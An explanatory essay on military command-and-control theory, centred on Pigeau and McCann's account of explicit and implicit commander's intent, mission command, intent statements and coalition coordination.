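# Explicit and Implicit Intent in Command-and-Control Theory

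## Orders, commander's intent and the Canadian research programme

Command-and-control theory is the study of how military commanders direct large numbers of people towards a goal. Part of it concerns the commander's intent, which is the result a commander wants from an operation and the reasons for wanting it. From the mid-1990s, two Canadian defence scientists, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, argued that commanders put only part of their intent into words. They called the stated part explicit intent and the unstated part implicit intent, and they defined command and control as getting people to share intent. Their theory is part of a much older argument among soldiers about how much an order should contain.

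### Orders and the failure of plans

An order is a spoken, written or signalled communication in which a superior instructs subordinates. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's manual on command and control, sets out a standard form with five paragraphs, headed situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The situation paragraph describes the enemy and friendly forces. The mission paragraph gives the unit's own task and its purpose, usually in one sentence. In the execution paragraph, the commander explains how the operation should unfold and gives each subordinate unit its tasks. The sustainment paragraph covers supplies and medical care, and the command and signal paragraph covers who commands from where and how units will communicate.

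A written order describes events that have not happened yet, so its writer has to guess. The enemy may do something unexpected, a road may turn out to be impassable, or units may use fuel faster than the staff had estimated. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that planners could calculate how to assemble an army but could foresee little with certainty once it had met the enemy's main force. Soldiers use the word "friction" for the obstacles that make even simple tasks hard in war. No commander can learn enough, fast enough, to make every decision in a battle, and the people on the spot can often see more clearly what is happening in front of them.

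The invasion of Sicily in 1943 is an extreme case. On the night of 9 July, winds of up to 40 knots scattered about 3,400 American paratroopers far from the drop zones on which the plan depended. They were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the troops landing by sea. Small groups tried to do this wherever they landed, cutting communication lines, blocking roads and attacking enemy positions. The highest German estimates of their strength were ten times the real figure. The US Army uses the story to teach initiative, but manuals select successful examples, so it doesn't show how often scattered troops do this well.

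### Mission command

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. It goes back to the Prussian officers who reformed their army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. Their successors, Moltke among them, developed *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", which the German army wrote into its regulations in 1888. A Prussian commander gave a subordinate a goal, the resources and a time limit. The subordinate could then depart from earlier instructions if the situation called for it, provided that he stayed within the commander's intent. Under similar American regulations of 1905, an order was to contain whatever lay beyond the subordinate's independent authority, "but nothing more".

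Current US Army doctrine in *ADP 6-0* gives subordinates a duty, not just permission, to act on their own judgement when their orders no longer fit the situation. If they are unsure whether to call the commander first or seize a passing opportunity, they should act, as long as they can do so within the commander's intent.

Mission command depends on able subordinates and mutual trust, and even its advocates treat it as a matter of degree. An air assault, for example, needs exact timing while the helicopters are flying and landing, but much looser control once the troops are on the ground. Colonel Bernd Horn of the Canadian army, in his chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), warns that mission command may not suit inexperienced soldiers, some coalition partners, or crises that demand quick and decisive action. Armies also differ in how fully they practise it. Stewart's *Mission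 Command* (2009) quotes the American general Wesley Clark, who fell out with his British subordinate Mike Jackson during the Kosovo campaign. Clark thought that British field commanders did receive mission-type orders, whereas the American military aspired to the model "but has seldom seemed to attain it".

### The intent statement

Subordinates who may choose their own method need to know what purpose it must serve. The intent statement, a short paragraph in the written order, is meant to tell them. Commanders consider it important enough to write themselves. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders had gone out in his name but that he had drafted only the intention in them.

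In Stouffer and Farley's volume, the Canadian defence scientists David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski describe the usual statement of intent as having a purpose, a method and a desired end state. The purpose explains why the force is carrying out the operation, in terms of what the higher commander is trying to do. The end state describes where the friendly force should be afterwards, what condition the enemy should be in, who should hold the ground and how civilians should be faring. Some military writers want the method left out because they think it blurs the goal and discourages initiative. The US Army replaces it with "key tasks", the things the whole force must do to reach the end state. It wants the statement to be no longer than a brief paragraph, and simple enough for soldiers two levels down to remember without the order in front of them.

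A letter from the American Civil War, which the US Army presents as a model, illustrates these parts. On 4 April 1864 the Union commander, Ulysses Grant, wrote to his subordinate William Sherman about the coming campaign. The purpose was to work all parts of the army together towards a common centre. Sherman's task was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and get as far as he could into enemy country, damaging its war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman, who was "free to execute it in your own way", and asked only to see his plan early. Sherman replied six days later that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant's instructions, as *ADP 6-0* quotes them, do not include this point, which Sherman inferred from the purpose.

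Horn's two examples from his own army suggest that the wording of an order may matter less than one would expect. In August 1994 the Canadian general commanding the UN mission in Rwanda, short of troops, sent a single platoon to a region where he had reports of mass killings. Its simple directive was to provide a presence to reassure the population and to find out whether the reports were true. The platoon, fewer than 40 soldiers, patrolled so heavily that local commanders believed one or two companies had arrived, and villagers began to come home. Horn attributes this success to the platoon's clear understanding of what the general wanted.

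His other example is a failure of his own. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 he gave his company commanders detailed orders covering the situation as he knew it, probable tasks and locations, and his intent, and he was satisfied with them. Months later he saw the three lines that one platoon commander had passed on to his sections: no idea what is happening, be prepared to move, could be anywhere. Two anecdotes cannot settle why a bare directive worked in one case and the content of full orders was lost in another, but they make it hard to believe that the text alone explains the difference.

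### A research programme in Toronto

In 1993 Pigeau and McCann took on the job of setting up a research programme on command and control (C2) at Canada's Defence and Civil Institute of Environmental Medicine in Toronto. To learn what the subject covered, they spent about a year reading the literature, consulting colleagues at home and abroad, attending military conferences, sitting in on meetings about new C2 systems, and interviewing commanders from all the services. By the end, as they recount in *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), they agreed with the defence analyst Greg Foster, who had called the state of C2 theory "inchoate" and "seemingly random".

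Pigeau and McCann were troubled that almost all the research went into better information and communication systems, and hardly any into what commanders do. In their foreword to Stouffer and Farley's volume, they recalled that commanders liked the technology but rated it fairly low among the reasons why missions succeed. The commanders talked more about motivating people, coping with stress, taking responsibility and earning trust, and they regarded getting their intent across as indispensable. Pigeau and McCann were writing well over a decade later and gave no figures, and commanders may well underrate equipment that works. But the recollection explains why two scientists whose field was full of engineers turned to psychology.

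Pigeau and McCann also objected to the official definitions, which they found circular. Curts and Campbell (2006), in *Rethinking Command & Control*, print NATO's 1988 definitions beside the Canadian ones, and the complaint holds up. NATO defines "command" as the authority of an individual to direct, co-ordinate and control military forces, and "control" as the authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. "Command and control" is the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces, followed by a list of the means (personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures). Command is thus defined in terms of control, control is defined in terms of a commander, and the combined term adds little beyond the list. A reader can learn from these definitions who may give orders, but not why some orders produce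 the intended result and others do not.

### Control and command

Pigeau and McCann began by rethinking control. In engineering, control means feedback, as when a thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and acts to close the gap. Military control, in their usage, includes such devices, but also standard procedures, plans, weapon systems, military law, the rules of engagement (which regulate the use of force) and even the chain of command. All of these narrow down what people might do, which reduces uncertainty and speeds up action. They also reduce flexibility, because settling on one procedure rules out others that might have suited the case better. Pigeau and McCann define control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk". An earlier wording, which Curts and Campbell reproduce, gives managing risk as the only purpose.

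Pigeau and McCann define control broadly but reserve creativity and will for command. People invented every procedure that an army uses, and people have to change those procedures when they no longer fit events. Command is therefore "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and the word "human" is deliberate because they assume that only humans command. By will they mean "diligent purposefulness", which needs both motivation and opportunity. They illustrate motivation with the work-to-rule protest, in which employees do only what their written duties require. This can badly slow a factory because workers withhold the creativity they normally use, unasked, to solve the small problems that the rules don't cover.

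Command in this sense has little to do with rank. If a platoon commander receives an order from a company commander and passes it unchanged to a section sergeant, Pigeau and McCann hold that he has only exercised control, because he created nothing, though most people would say he had given a command. He would have been commanding if he had interpreted the order and altered it to suit the circumstances before passing it on. A pilot alone in a fighter aircraft can command, even with nobody to give orders to.

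Most acts mix the two, and their example is firing a rifle. Deciding when to pull the trigger is an act of command, because the person judges whether the conditions are right and whether it is safe, and accepts responsibility for hitting or missing. Continuing to fire at the same target, watching where the shots land and correcting the aim, is control. If a second person decides exactly when to start and stop, that person commands and the one holding the rifle controls. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to automate orders, because a system that carries an order down the chain word for word does control, on these definitions, however quickly and accurately it does it.

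### Command and control as common intent

Pigeau and McCann's 2002 article does not define the combined term, C2. They had defined it in 1996, and their chapter in *The Operational Art* (2006) repeats the definition: "the establishment of common intent to achieve co-ordinated action". Co-ordinated action means arranging resources and effort in time and space so that the effects of the mission fit together. Common intent is roughly the intent that a commander and subordinates share. The definition does not mention authority or equipment.

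Under the NATO wording, C2 exists as soon as somebody holds the authority and has the means to use it, whereas under the Canadian wording it exists only to the extent that people share an intent. Nobody using the Canadian definition can therefore judge how well C2 is working, or what a new network contributes to it, without knowing what an intent consists of and how it passes from one person to another. Bryant, Blais and Baranski, who worked at the same Toronto laboratory under its later name, recognized that this definition could replace one circularity with another. If common intent is essential to C2 merely because C2 means establishing common intent, no observation could ever count against the theory. In Stouffer and Farley's volume, they proposed defining intent independently, finding ways to measure it, and then testing whether forces that share more of it perform better. They thought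 in 2008 that much of that work remained to be done.

Pigeau and McCann define intent as an aim or purpose "with all of its associated connotations". Their chapter gives the example of a force that must secure and stabilise an area so that humanitarian relief can get through. The commander can add instructions and clarify them, but at some point the force has to act. Subordinates must then fill in whatever remains unsaid, and the commander assumes they will do so correctly. This unsaid part is implicit intent. In the theory, it is much larger than the explicit part, and it draws on military custom and, at a deeper level, the culture in which a soldier grew up.

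Some orders are now machine-readable, meaning they are written in a fixed vocabulary and structure that software can process. Unlike a human reader, software has no upbringing to draw on when interpreting an order. If much of a commander's intent is never stated, it is unclear how much of it a machine-readable order could contain.

Pigeau and McCann hold that most intent goes unstated, and that people come to share it largely by training and working together. They also hold that unstated intent rules out illegal, unprofessional and unethical actions, leaving subordinates to search among the rest. Soldiers and researchers disagree about how much a commander should put in writing. Stewart suspects that national habit plays a part, with some armies using orders to point towards a particular solution and others using them to set a boundary. Designers of formal languages for military orders maintain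 that commanders can also write intent for machines. An opposing claim is that only humans can command. If so, a machine might store every word of an order, and even much of what lay behind it, and still be capable only of control. These disputes depend partly on how often subordinates in experiments do what their commanders had in mind, and on how much of what orders leave out present AI systems can supply.

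## The view that most intent goes unstated

Pigeau and McCann developed their account of intent over about five years. *Putting "Command" back into Command and Control*, a 1995 conference paper, distinguished command from control, and *Taking Command of C2* (1996) defined the two together in terms of common intent. Their 2000 chapter, *Redefining Command and Control*, explained what intent consists of and how it passes between people. Day, a major who wanted the Canadian Forces to base their doctrine on the theory, follows all three works closely in *The Right Tool for the Job*, a master's paper for the Canadian Forces College.

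### Stated and unstated intent

In the 2000 chapter, Pigeau and McCann define intent as the "general connotation of a specific aim or purpose", which is similar in meaning to their later wording. If the aim is to take a town, the intent includes why the commander wants it, how much damage is tolerable and who will run it afterwards.

Explicit intent includes the written order, the questions subordinates ask about it, and the answers they get. Day's examples of implicit intent are how much risk the commander is willing to take, how the troops should treat the environment, and how the operation would look if the press found out about it. Bryant, Blais and Baranski, in Stouffer and Farley's volume, describe implicit intent more broadly, as the internalised knowledge, expectations and beliefs that guide what people do. People are largely unconscious of some of these. Pigeau and McCann compare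 intent to an iceberg, with the explicit part above the water.

The theory does more than observe that orders are brief, because it includes expectations that commanders don't know they hold. Commanders leave some things out to keep the order short, and could easily add a sentence about the press. They leave other things out because they have never noticed that they expect them. An officer who has always assumed that a unit hands over its position in good order may discover the assumption only when a foreign unit leaves without doing so. A longer order would fix only the first kind of omission, but Pigeau and McCann use one name for both. Bryant, Blais and Baranski liken implicit intent to tacit knowledge, which people show in action but have not put into words. The comparison suits the officer's habit better than it suits a level of acceptable risk, which a commander could state in a line.

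In their 1996 paper, Pigeau and McCann also gave reasons to doubt that writing more is the general remedy. Orders count as control in their scheme, and every control measure rests on the assumptions of the people who devised it. Following a rule that has outlived its purpose wastes effort. Too many rules leave people no room to decide anything, so they give up initiative and, eventually, responsibility. Pigeau and McCann suspected that armies accumulate rules anyway because control is easier to describe and measure than command, so a headquarters that adds a procedure can always show that it has acted.

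On this account, intent belongs to individuals. The commander has an intent, partly stated and partly unstated, and so does each subordinate who has read the order and formed an idea of what it requires. Common intent is the overlap between these intents. Stewart (2006) quotes Pigeau and McCann's definition of it as "the sum of shared explicit intent plus operationally relevant shared implicit intent". The words "operationally relevant" exclude what people share that has no bearing on the operation, such as much of what two officers have in common because they come from the same town.

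Stewart applied that qualification to an imagined force that has to switch from combat to peace support. Its doctrine, training and experience all concern combat, so much of what its members share is no longer relevant and their common intent falls. Headquarters has to compensate with extra instructions until the force learns its new work. Stewart's curves are hypothetical and not based on data, but they follow from the definition. They imply that how much intent a group shares depends on the task.

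### The intent pyramid

Pigeau and McCann draw a person's intent as a pyramid with four layers. Explicit intent is the small layer at the top. Below it are personal expectations, which come from the person's style and experience. Next are military expectations, which soldiers acquire through training, doctrine, tradition and ethos (an army's sense of what its members stand for). Cultural expectations form the base and consist of the values, norms and national pride that people absorb from their society. Each layer supports and shapes the one above it, and a layer's area represents its importance.

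Farrell (2004), in *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*, gives "capture the hill" as an example of explicit intent and suggests that staff members might silently add "with minimal battle damage" or "with Air Force assets only", depending on their jobs. If a major gave the same order to a captain commanding an infantry company, the captain could ask when she wants the hill and whether he may have artillery, and her answers would become part of the explicit intent.

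He adds to this the personal layer, which is what he knows of the major. Perhaps he has seen her call off two attacks because too many soldiers were dying, and concludes that she would rather take the hill late than lose many lives for it. A captain who arrived last week would read the same three words without knowing this.

When a major orders an officer to capture a hill, the officer knows from training that he must also hold it. He will post sentries, prepare for a counterattack, get the wounded down and report, and neither he nor the major will think any of this worth mentioning. Another army might train its officers to respond differently to the same order.

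The cultural layer is harder to notice because it mostly removes options before he considers them. If a family is sheltering in a farmhouse on the slope, it does not occur to him to shell the house to save an hour. He would be puzzled, and possibly offended, if the major had explicitly forbidden it.

Pigeau and McCann call the stated layer the most visible and the least influential. The captain's whole background shapes how he reads the order, and the order does very little to change that background. Two captains with different training and upbringing could do quite different things when given the same order, and two with the same background would probably do much the same thing even if the major had worded the order differently.

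Expectations in one layer can also conflict with those in another, as when a soldier's army expects something that his upbringing taught him to despise. Pigeau and McCann think that such a conflict causes stress until the person changes one of the expectations, and that the ones nearest the base are the hardest to change. They define leadership as resolving conflicts within and between people so that a group can reach common intent. In their view, an autocratic leader relies on explicit intent and does not try to share implicit intent, while a charismatic leader's followers adopt his vision because it relieves their own conflicts. Pigeau and McCann concentrate on leaders between these extremes, who exchange things with their followers to the benefit of both, often without either side being fully aware of it.

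### How people come to share intent

Pigeau and McCann adapted their account of how people share intent from Ikujiro Nonaka, a Japanese management scholar who studied how companies create knowledge. Nonaka separated knowledge that people have put into words from know-how that they have not, and described how each spreads and turns into the other. Pigeau and McCann apply this scheme to intent, keeping three of his terms (socialization, externalization and internalization) and calling the exchange of explicit intent "dialogue".

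People exchange explicit intent through dialogue. For example, a commander briefs a subordinate, the subordinate repeats the task in his own words, and the commander corrects him. They need a common language that both know reasonably well and a medium that can carry the exchange. With these, a group can settle a good deal in an hour.

People pass on implicit intent through socialization, without stating it. Those who serve together gradually form a picture of what the others expect by watching what they do, praise and let pass. This works in both directions. Peers, supervisors and commanders have the strongest effect because their opinion matters most to the person watching. Steady contact works better than occasional contact.

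Externalization makes a person's implicit intent explicit. Because the values in implicit intent are hard to state directly, people try to convey them through examples, metaphors and parables, as when a colonel tells new officers about a lieutenant he once admired.

Internalization turns one person's explicit intent into another's implicit intent. A recruit obeys a written rule about cleaning his rifle, and a year later feels uneasy if he hasn't cleaned it. He may not notice the change. But words achieve little if the people around him behave as if they didn't mean them. The British Army in the Second World War may be an example. Stewart cites a military writer who thought any modern theorist of manoeuvre could be proud of the army's Field Service Regulations of 1935, but judged the army that fought the war ponderous. Michael Howard, a historian who served in it, recalled little encouragement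 of initiative. These are two men's judgements, and shortages or inexperience can also make an army ponderous, but they are consistent with the idea that officers learn more from how their superiors treat them than from the manual.

People share explicit intent in bursts, at briefings and planning meetings, and by externalizing what they can. Socialization and internalization go on almost all the time, even when nobody intends them to, but they take far longer to produce a result. One reason is that people can't observe a value directly. A captain might learn what a major thinks about casualties only by being there when she has to choose, and such occasions are unpredictable. Pigeau and McCann conclude that a group can make only so much intent common in a given time, and that commanders should build up the implicit part beforehand, during training and preparation, because they won't have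 time during operations.

Some commanders seem to work in roughly this way. Stewart describes an interview study in which Beausang found some agreement among Swedish and Canadian commanders that they work hard to make their intent clear early in an operation and ease off later. They preferred to do this face to face. The commanders were describing their own practice, which may be less consistent than they believe.

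Stewart also thinks that trust built over years can be lost quickly. Subordinates act on their own judgement because they trust their superiors to support them when they make honest mistakes. If a headquarters keeps taking back decisions it had delegated, even for good reasons, they may conclude that the trust was never real. Stewart doesn't know how often or for how long a commander could do this before subordinates reached that conclusion, and he suggests that an order tightening control should explain why.

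### Why coalitions share less

Pigeau and McCann define common intent as the sum of shared explicit and shared implicit intent, which makes it harder for coalitions to achieve. Armies from different countries have trained separately, under different doctrines, and have recruited from different societies. They therefore share less implicit intent than a single army does, and they rarely have enough time together to build more. If a commander needs a certain amount of common intent before it is safe to begin, shared explicit intent has to make up the difference. Pigeau and McCann accordingly suggest that he can either state more of his intent or use only those of his forces that already share the most implicit intent.

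Stating more intent is also harder in a coalition, because dialogue requires fluency in a common language. An organisation that depends on stated intent works best on familiar problems. Day's example is NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, which spent the Cold War perfecting checklists for a Soviet attack. On 11 September 2001 it faced a threat from a direction that nobody had rehearsed. Pigeau and McCann would expect people who share a lot of implicit intent to do better in such a situation, because they can make decisions at a low level and still act consistently.

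Farrell watched a coalition headquarters struggle with this in a multinational planning experiment led by the United States. Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom also took part, and each nation worked from its own country over a computer network. The headquarters, with about 64 people, had two weeks to turn strategic objectives into orders, using a planning method that was new to most of them. After the first day it was obvious that the nations had different ideas of what "command-led" planning meant. The Germans expected the commander to give some high-level guidance, the British expected him to be closely involved in the planning tasks, and the Americans' expectations were somewhere in between. The commander's initial guidance repeated the strategic objectives and left the staff to derive the effects he wanted.

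The staff never managed to produce the final order. Farrell blamed the conflicting expectations, poor training and a reorganisation during the first two days. He also lists 18 factors that could confuse any comparison with the NATO headquarters that ran the same experiment from a single building, so nobody can say how much of the failure came from unshared intent. The mismatch in expectations is still instructive because it had nothing to do with the mission. All these officers could read the commander's guidance, but they disagreed about how much a commander should have said, and nobody thinks to put that kind of expectation into an order.

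### Shared mental models and common ground

Pigeau and McCann's evidence came mostly from commanders and the literature on command, but psychologists studying other things had reached similar conclusions. Those who study teams use the term "mental model" for a person's simplified representation of how a system works, which the person can use to predict what the system will do next. When the members of a crew have similar models of their equipment, their task and one another's roles, each can tell what the others are about to need and supply it unasked. When they don't, somebody does the wrong thing or acts too late, and at high speed one such lapse can make the whole team fail.

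Bryant, Blais and Baranski cite several studies that support this view, including work showing that teams must see goals and contingencies in the same way to solve command problems. They think a shared mental model is very similar to common intent and differs mainly in scale. Team researchers have usually studied narrow tasks and described them as procedures, whereas common intent must cover the purpose of a mission. Farrell makes a related comparison with situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen. Two officers may notice different things on the same map, and he takes Pigeau and McCann to be concerned with the expectations and values that would lead both to notice the same things.

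The psychologist Herbert Clark developed the idea of common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people hold mutually, by studying conversation. Speakers leave most of the information behind a message unstated. They choose words that will call it up in the listener's memory, and the listener signals understanding or asks for more until both are satisfied. Someone can say "the usual place at six" to an old friend but would have to say more to a stranger. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended Clark's work to teams in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. They argue that people can co-ordinate only if they can predict one another's attitudes and actions, that this predictability depends on common ground, and that co-ordination also requires a basic compact, an often tacit agreement to support it.

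Clark's idea includes a condition that Pigeau and McCann's definition leaves out. Common ground is mutual, meaning that each person holds the belief and supposes that the other does too. If the major and the captain both assume that the company will stay on the hill, the expectation is part of their common intent under that definition. But the major cannot safely leave it out of the order unless she has some reason to think that the captain assumes it. A commander who wants to be brief therefore needs to know what her subordinates assume, as well as share their assumptions.

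These parallels give the theory support it otherwise lacks. Many experiments support the idea of common ground and show that people are good at tailoring what they say to their listener. But few of these experiments took place in large organisations, and Bryant, Blais and Baranski admitted that nobody knew how common ground develops in an organisation like the Canadian Forces, or how the organisation's structure and habits affect it. Neither the research on teams nor the research on conversation depends on sorting unstated knowledge into personal, military and cultural layers.

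### Whether the layers are in the right order

Bryant, Blais and Baranski accept most of the theory but doubt the pyramid. They write that nothing shows in advance that the influence of the three implicit layers follows such an orderly sequence. They also think that the layers overlap. Armies develop within a culture and carry its assumptions, and the culture changes as its people and institutions change. This makes it difficult to assign a given belief to one layer. The captain who never considers shelling the farmhouse may owe this to his parents, his instruction in the laws of war or something he saw on an earlier tour, and he may not know which.

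The order of the layers matters in practice in a coalition. If cultural expectations outweigh military ones, a Canadian commander shares more relevant intent with a Canadian civil servant than with a British infantry officer, so she should expect the civil servant to be better at filling in what "capture the hill" leaves out. Hardly anyone would believe that, though the civil servant might well be a better guide to how Canadian voters will react to a photograph of the farmhouse. How much a layer matters seems to depend on what the subordinate has to decide, and a single drawing with fixed areas cannot represent that.

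The claim that the stated layer is the least influential has the same problem. Years of shared upbringing would not tell the captain which hill the major has in mind. Explicit intent settles that completely, and implicit intent settles most of what he does on the way up. The claim that the unstated part is larger is also hard to test because, by definition, that part includes every relevant thing nobody has said, and such a list has no obvious end. The iceberg is a reasonable picture of unstated intent, but it doesn't measure how much of it there is.

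The central claim, that an order is incomplete without what its reader brings to it, does not depend on the pyramid. Research on conversation supports it independently of anything soldiers say about command. The claim that people acquire the unstated part slowly, by working together, does not depend on the pyramid either, but the evidence for it is weaker, mainly interviews and historical examples.

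The layers are still useful as a rough guide to how long a gap will take to close. A commander can explain a personal preference in a briefing, but changing a unit's drills takes weeks or months of exercises, and she can do very little about what her soldiers learned as children. Pigeau and McCann proposed this ranking of expectations by how hard they are to change alongside the ranking by influence. It is the more believable of the two, though it also needs testing. By then they had also described unstated intent differently, treating it in *The Operational Art* as a limit on the solutions that subordinates may choose, and a limit can work the same way whichever layer it comes from.

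## The view that unstated intent sets limits on acceptable solutions

Pigeau and McCann's 2006 chapter in *The Operational Art* leaves out the pyramid and concentrates on how implicit intent "guides or bounds (but does not direct)" what subordinates do in unforeseen circumstances. The chapter says that commanders leave implicit intent unsaid "for reasons of expediency", whereas in 2000 Pigeau and McCann had described its deepest beliefs as largely unconscious.

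Pigeau and McCann begin with society. They think that a democracy governs its armed forces partly through laws, regulations and procedures, but depends even more on soldiers following the spirit of those rules. In a confused situation, soldiers have to work out for themselves what kind of response their society would want and how strong it should be. An army's relationship to its society is thus roughly that of a subordinate to a commander.

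Their example of a force that must secure an area for humanitarian relief can be made more specific. Suppose a lieutenant is escorting food trucks to a town by the main road, as ordered, and finds that a militia has blocked it. His radio isn't working, and his orders contain nothing about a roadblock.

### Imposed control and spontaneous co-ordination

Pigeau and McCann distinguish two ways an army can coordinate the lieutenant's actions with everyone else's. One is to impose control through structures, procedures and instructions. Such controls make an army less flexible and take people and money to maintain. If they multiply unchecked, maintaining them eventually costs more than they are worth.

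The other way is to let co-ordination arise spontaneously, with little or no direction. Pigeau and McCann anticipated the objection that order nobody imposes must be haphazard, and answered it with examples from nature. Water forms regular hexagonal currents when heated gently. Termites build elaborate nests although each responds only to its immediate surroundings.

A more serious objection is that an army cannot wait for order to emerge. Evolution had millions of years to produce the termite, and most of its failures have vanished. Pigeau and McCann accept that spontaneous behaviour can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right. But people, unlike termites, can think about a larger aim and agree on a plan before they act. Children who meet in the street to play hockey, for example, form teams without an organiser. Pigeau and McCann concede that this shows only that people can co-ordinate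 spontaneously, not that they will do so correctly when it matters.

The hockey game is a better example than the termites, though perhaps for a reason that Pigeau and McCann do not give. The children can play without an organiser because they all learned the rules before the game began, including what counts as a goal and that nobody may swing a stick at another player's head. Pigeau and McCann's account of intent also relies on freedom within shared rules. Explicit intent corresponds roughly to imposed control, and implicit intent to the conditions under which people can safely co-ordinate themselves.

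### Ruling out solutions in advance

An open-ended problem has infinitely many possible solutions, and the lieutenant has perhaps a few minutes to pick one. Pigeau and McCann think that soldiers in his position mostly choose an appropriate solution that fits in with what others are doing, although they offer no figures. They attribute this to principles that soldiers already hold and that apply to every problem. These principles exclude most of the possible solutions before any particular problem arises.

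They represent possible solutions as a space with three axes, which run from legal to illegal, from professional to unprofessional, and from ethical to unethical. An acceptable solution must be legal, professional, and ethical. At the roadblock, the lieutenant could open fire on men who have threatened nobody, which would be illegal. He could leave the trucks unguarded while he looks for another road, which would be unprofessional. He could get the militia to let him through by naming the villagers who have complained about it, which would be unethical. If he rules out all such actions, he can still negotiate, wait, turn back, take another road under guard, or have his soldiers carry the food across the fields.

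In the drawing, each axis divides the space in half, so the acceptable part is ½ × ½ × ½, or one-eighth of the whole. Pigeau and McCann explain in a note that they chose this proportion because it was easy to draw. They think the real share is probably much smaller, since unacceptable solutions are likely to take up more than half of each axis. If only a quarter of each axis were acceptable, for instance, the share would be one sixty-fourth.

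This arithmetic works only if the three axes are independent, but they overlap. Shooting at harmless people is illegal, unprofessional and unethical, so once the law excludes it, the other two principles exclude nothing more. If the axes coincided completely, half the space would remain instead of an eighth. The principles rule out many bad solutions, but a fixed fraction of an infinite number is still infinite, so the lieutenant still has to search for a good one. Pigeau and McCann seem to recognise this, because they later describe the acceptable space as still vast and say that subordinates must search it quickly.

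In the theory, explicit intent lies inside this acceptable space. By stating an aim, the commander indicates in advance where she thinks the correct solution lies. The lieutenant's orders to use the main road were such a guess, and the roadblock has shown it to be wrong. The limits on what he may do still apply, because they never depended on the road being open. Unstated intent can therefore remain useful after events have made the stated intent obsolete.

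Pigeau and McCann take the three main principles from *Duty with Honour*, a 2003 manual on the military profession in Canada. The army, navy and air force add physical, logistical and safety restrictions, and a commander can establish further principles with her subordinates during exercises. An organisation has to work hard to keep all these principles clear and consistent, or its members will face situations in which the legal solution looks unethical. It also has to teach them, usually over a whole career, which Pigeau and McCann call a form of organisational indoctrination. They warn that subordinates are more likely to misread an order whose aim is close to one of the limits. If a commander tells the lieutenant to be very firm with anyone who obstructs him, the lieutenant could easily go too far.

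Using intent to limit the range of acceptable solutions had a partial precedent. Stewart notes that two American writers on command, David Alberts and Richard Hayes, had already distinguished "problem bounding" orders, which state objectives in general terms, from "problem solving" orders, which give more guidance on how to reach them. Pigeau and McCann also explained where the limits come from when the order doesn't state them.

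Limits alone do not co-ordinate people's actions, however. Two lieutenants could each choose a legal, professional and ethical solution and still arrive at the same narrow bridge from opposite directions. Pigeau and McCann reason that the more closely people agree on what is acceptable, the fewer things they might do and the more likely their actions are to fit together. This is plausible if the limits include habits the unit has formed in exercises, such as which truck gives way, but much less plausible if they include only law and ethics, which leave a very wide choice.

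### Saying what not to do

A commander who doubts that her subordinates have understood the aim can explain it again. If she doubts that they share her principles, she must also tell them what not to do. Pigeau and McCann point out that this can take a very long time, since unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones.

If she trained the platoon herself, she might say only that the town needs the food by Friday. If she knows nothing about the platoon, she might add that it must not fire on unarmed people, accept payment, trade food for passage, take hostages or abandon the trucks. Each item would remind her of another, and the platoon might take anything she left out as permitted.

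Pigeau and McCann probably overstate the difficulty of stating limits explicitly, because one general rule can exclude any number of actions. A single sentence is enough to order troops to obey the law of armed conflict, and armies routinely issue rules of engagement. Pigeau and McCann's argument is stronger for professional and ethical principles. An instruction to behave professionally is just as short, but it is useful only to someone who already has much the same idea of professional behaviour as the commander.

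Commanders seem to leave most prohibitions out of their statements of intent. Stewart's chapter in Stouffer and Farley's volume cites a study by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which only five of 35 US Army intent statements mentioned "anti-goals", meaning outcomes that the commander did not want. This is consistent with commanders relying on shared principles, though they may also have put their prohibitions elsewhere in the order. Stewart suggests that subordinates may need implicit intent most to recognise what a commander does not want, because orders concentrate on what commanders do want.

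The theory gives another reason why coalitions are difficult to command. Pigeau and McCann hypothesise that if national contingents disagree about which solutions are acceptable, the range of things they might do widens and they are less likely to co-ordinate spontaneously.

### Three things for a commander to judge

In 2000 Pigeau and McCann concentrated on how people share intent, mainly through dialogue and socialization. By 2006 they thought that these were necessary but not sufficient. They asserted that the right balance between explicit and implicit intent depends on how much knowledge subordinates share, whether their reasoning ability is comparable, and how far they share a commitment to the mission.

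Shared knowledge covers both the aim of the mission and the principles that limit how people may pursue it. To show how much this involves, Pigeau and McCann reproduce researcher David Noble's list of 12 kinds of knowledge that a team needs. The list includes what a good result looks like, how busy the other members are, how the team settles disagreements and whether its plan will still work. Pigeau and McCann call the list daunting and say it may be incomplete.

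Pigeau and McCann include reasoning ability because a subordinate can know the aim and the principles and still be unable to find a solution. They point out that research on shared mental models grew out of studies of the operations rooms of American warships, and that related work on situation awareness drew on aircrews. These were small teams of people with roughly similar abilities. A coalition headquarters mixes officers, other ranks and civilians from several countries, so its commander cannot assume that they will all draw the same conclusions from the same facts. Pigeau and McCann advise commanders to identify the people who can think a problem through and give them the key posts, to match the difficulty of each task to the person doing it, and to see that their subordinate commanders do the same. Senior commanders told the researchers that they already worked this way.

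Commitment matters because subordinates may understand a commander perfectly and still not do what she wants. Pigeau and McCann return to the work-to-rule protest, which they had used in 2002 to illustrate human will. Soldiers could pretend not to understand part of an order and follow its letter instead of its spirit. Pigeau and McCann think this kind of collective obstruction is rare in armies, except perhaps as a prelude to mutiny, but they also think individuals differ considerably in how hard they try.

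The protest also shows that limits on acceptable solutions are not enough. If the lieutenant turns round at the roadblock and reports that the road is closed, he may have broken no law or regulation, but the town still has no food. Pigeau and McCann therefore want commanders to treat explaining their intent as a chance to motivate people as well as inform them.

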